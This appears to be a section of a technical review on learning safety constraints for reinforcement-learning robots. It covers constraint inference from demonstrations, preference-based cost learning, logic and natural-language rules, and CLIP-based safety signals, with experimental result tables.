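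The results on transfer favour keeping costs separate from the reward. Suppose an expert ignores a shortcut worth 2 points because it crosses a hazard. A reward correction of −3 explains that choice. In a new task where the shortcut is worth 5 points, the corrected reward for taking it is still 2, so the robot drives through the hazard. A learned cost of 1 per crossing, with a threshold of zero, rules out the shortcut however many points it is worth. Yue and colleagues prove that a transferred cost function preserves safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share, while a change in the reward or the physics can cancel a correction.

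CRAX offers some evidence of reliability, since PPO-Lagrangian stayed within its threshold on harder levels where a fixed penalty usually failed. That comparison used hand-written costs, so it doesn't show that a learned cost would work as well.

### Constraints from demonstrations

*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as using recordings of experts' behaviour to infer the constraints they implicitly follow. If an expert passes up a route with a higher reward, something must forbid that route. Scobee and Sastry (2019) described an early method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It adds constraints one at a time, choosing whichever best explains the demonstrations. They tested it on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people navigating around an obstacle.

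Inferring a constraint from demonstrations is difficult because many constraints explain the same behaviour. If an expert drives to the left of a pillar, a ban on hitting the pillar explains the route, and so does a ban on every other route. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that inference typically produces constraints that forbid everything the expert didn't do. To avoid this, they use demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot moves differently when it makes a sandwich and when it clears the table, but it shouldn't break a plate in either case.

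Some learned constraints carry over to other robots. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applied constraints learned with the four-legged Ant to a simple point robot and to an Ant with two legs disabled, and both reached expert-level performance. With constraints from two comparison methods, the robots earned less reward than they did when trained without constraints, apparently because those constraints ruled out too much.

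A safe expert never enters a state from which failure is inevitable, so its demonstrations can't distinguish those states from actual failures. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy et al., 2025) proves that an idealised method for inferring constraints from these demonstrations recovers the set of all such states, which is everything outside the largest invariant safe set. The recovered set depends on the demonstrator's physics, unlike the location of a tree or a ceiling.

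A constraint learned from flights of the vertical drone with 15-newton motors would permit it to fall at 3 m/s at a height of 1 m, which is just within the constraint's limit. With the 12-newton motors considered earlier, a drone falling at that speed from that height would hit the floor at about 2.1 m/s even with full thrust. A constraint learned with the 12-newton motors would be safe for the drone with 15-newton motors, but needlessly strict.

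*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) reports a method that generalises across dynamics. The method starts with the demonstrator's equations of motion and input limits, which may help it separate what the robot couldn't do from what the expert chose not to do. This result is compatible with that of Qadri and colleagues, who warn only against naive transfer.

Methods that infer constraints from expert demonstrations cannot find a prohibition that never affected the expert's choices. If the best route in every demonstration happens to miss a vase, the recordings contain no evidence that hitting it is bad.

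### Constraints from comparisons

People who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to compare two recordings of it. PbCRL, the preference-based method from Li and colleagues, learns both a cost function and a threshold from such comparisons. It works as follows:

1. For each pair of recorded episodes, an annotator picks the safer one and marks each as safe or unsafe.
2. A neural network learns a cost for each combination of state and input. If the learned totals for two episodes are C₁ and C₂, the model predicts that the annotator will prefer the first with probability σ(C₂ − C₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Totals of −1 and 1 give a probability of 0.88. The safe and unsafe marks train the network to put safe episodes at or below zero and unsafe ones above it.
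3. A "dead zone" pushes unsafe episodes further above zero, and an additional training term encourages the learned totals to vary.
4. PPO-Lagrangian trains a policy with the learned cost and a threshold of zero. Annotators judge a small number of new episodes along the way, and the network learns from those too.

The dead zone is there because a correct ranking doesn't guarantee a correct average. Suppose four episodes have true costs of 0, 10, 20 and 90, and the threshold is 25. Their average is 30, so the policy is unsafe. A network could assign them totals of −3, −2, −1 and 1 and get every comparison and safety mark right. But the average would be −1.25, so the policy would appear safe. If the last total were 7, the average would be 0.25 and the policy would correctly appear unsafe. These tasks often produce a few episodes with very high costs because one collision tends to lead to others.

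A dead zone of width δ changes the model's probability that an episode is unsafe from σ(C) to σ(C − δ), where C is the episode's learned total. For an unsafe episode with C = 1, setting δ to 1 lowers that probability from 0.73 to 0.5, so training pushes C up almost twice as hard. Setting δ to 2 made the policies too cautious.

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost, and with PPO-BT, which learns from comparisons without the dead zone. Each cell gives the reward, with the true cost in brackets.

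| Task and threshold | PPO-Lagrangian, true cost | PbCRL | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 2,619 (4.8) | 2,367 (4.7) | 2,494 (5.6) |
| Walker2d, 5 | 3,057 (4.9) | 2,659 (4.6) | 2,807 (4.9) |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5,876 (5.0) | 5,247 (4.9) | 5,948 (5.9) |
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 (20.7) | 23.4 (18.5) | 24.3 (27.0) |

PbCRL's average cost was below the threshold on all four tasks, and on Push and Button. Lack of access to the true cost reduced its reward by 10 to 13 per cent on the running tasks, by 33 per cent on Push and by very little on Goal and Button. PPO-BT exceeded the threshold on every task except Walker2d, where it did better than PbCRL.

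A network's accuracy in classifying episodes was a poor predictor of how safe the resulting policy was. On Button, PPO-BT's network classified about 82 per cent of episodes correctly and PbCRL's about 80 per cent, but PPO-BT's policy exceeded the threshold of 40 by almost 11, while PbCRL's stayed under it.

A program labeled these robot episodes using the true cost and threshold, without any human judgment. This is common practice in the field because it makes experiments inexpensive and repeatable. The experiment therefore shows that PbCRL can reconstruct a constraint that someone has already written. If that constraint didn't cover a vase, the program's labels wouldn't either, whereas a person watching the recording might object. But people also make mistakes and contradict one another, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they don't.

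Answering the method's 20,000 queries per task would also take a person 167 hours, at 30 seconds per query. Most of the recordings came from a PPO-Lagrangian agent, which needs a cost signal to train. In an application without that signal, researchers would have to find another source of varied recordings.

### Rules in temporal logic and natural language

Temporal logic can express rules that a cost for each state can't, unless the state also records what has happened. For example, a designer can write "the drone never enters the room until the door is open". Wachi and colleagues say that such languages make it easier to use human knowledge in reinforcement learning. They also say that these languages have led to shielding, in which a separate component blocks inputs that could break the rule.

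Formal logic removes ambiguity about how the parts of a rule fit together, but someone still has to define the parts. If a program labels a door "open" as soon as it is 10 cm ajar, a drone can obey a rule to fly only through open doors and still hit the door.

Natural-language constraints are easier to write but harder to turn into a check. "Keep clear of the pillar" gives no distance, but a simulator needs a rule for whether 5 cm is enough. Wachi and colleagues consider natural-language constraints promising because of recent progress in language models. They cite a 2021 method by Yang and colleagues that interprets written constraints, but its interpreter learns from the environment's cost, so the designer still needs a working cost function during training.

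### Scores from vision-language models

Some recent methods avoid training an interpreter by using an existing vision-language model such as CLIP, which measures how well an image matches a sentence. In *Vision-Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CLIP to compare images of simulated driving with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They kept the ordinary collision cost and added two signals to PPO-Lagrangian. A match with desirable descriptions earned extra reward, and the average match with undesirable ones helped set the penalty on cost.

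They called an episode a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the threshold of 25.

| Setting | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP signals |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Bullet, car | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The improvement on the hard setting was larger than chance would easily explain, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. Its size is uncertain because two sets of training runs with the same configuration differed by 8.2 points. Some of the gain may come from cars that barely drove. With the CLIP signals, 28.6 per cent of episodes had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without them.

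On a separate racing task, neither CLIP signal rose in the 40 steps before a collision. Even if one had, the method would have lost most of the warning, because it discards the timing of undesirable matches by averaging them over a whole batch of episodes before adjusting the penalty. No policy completed a single stage of the racing route, and the lower costs were largely due to policies travelling shorter distances.

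In a follow-up study, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined what the CLIP score measures. They applied it to recordings of policies that had never received it, so the score couldn't have influenced the driving. They used a confidence value based on the difference between an image's match with safe captions and its match with dangerous ones. This value fell about 20 steps before contact, which looks like a useful warning.

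Further tests suggested another explanation. The fall was 1.37 standard deviations when hazards were far away, but only 0.34 when they were near, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Negating the four safe captions barely changed the result, but using captions about unrelated scenes reversed it. Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly tracks how closely an image resembles the scene all the captions describe, a racing car on a track. A car drifting off course matches that scene less well, whether or not a barrier is ahead.

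The signal also depended on the camera. In the racing task, it changed clearly before contact only in the view from the car, while in a Safety-Gymnasium Goal task it did so only in the overhead views. In the hard driving setting, using a constant in place of the confidence value reduced catastrophes about as much as using the real value, so a lower catastrophe rate doesn't show that the model detected any danger.

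These results concern one way of using CLIP, and other set-ups may do better. With a larger version of CLIP, or with two more distinct captions, the match with danger did rise before contact. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains robots controlled by vision-language-action models under a constraint on future safety costs, which a video model predicts from the robot's planned actions. This could give earlier warnings than a collision signal, but the constraint leaves out any danger the video model fails to predict.

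### From simulated hazards to real ones

A real laser scanner couldn't detect the hazards in Safety Gym that the robot can drive through. By default, the simulator looks up where objects are and adds this information to the robot's sensor readings, with a separate sensor for each kind of object, so the robot never has to work out whether something is a hazard. A physical robot would have to, and a policy that avoids every hazard identified for it could still drive into one it failed to recognise.

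Tomilin and colleagues tested part of this problem by replacing the usual readings with 64 × 64 pixel camera images. On the first levels of Goal, Push and Circle, all four methods earned less reward from images, and the constrained methods had more trouble staying within the threshold. On the other five tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, even when it could ignore cost.

There is less evidence from physical robots. Tomilin and colleagues note that policies trained in other simulators have worked on real machines, but they didn't test their own constraints on real machines. The humanoid and Crazyflie demonstrations described earlier came without violation rates. The remote-controlled race car stayed within its limit, but it learned from real driving, so it provides no evidence about constraints met in simulation.

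Researchers could also use a hardware test to measure how well the constraint captures the danger, if they counted harm separately from violations. Suppose a drone must keep its centre no higher than 2 m, and in 100 flights it breaks this constraint in 2 and scrapes the ceiling with its rotors in 7. In at least 5 of those 7 flights, the drone met the constraint.
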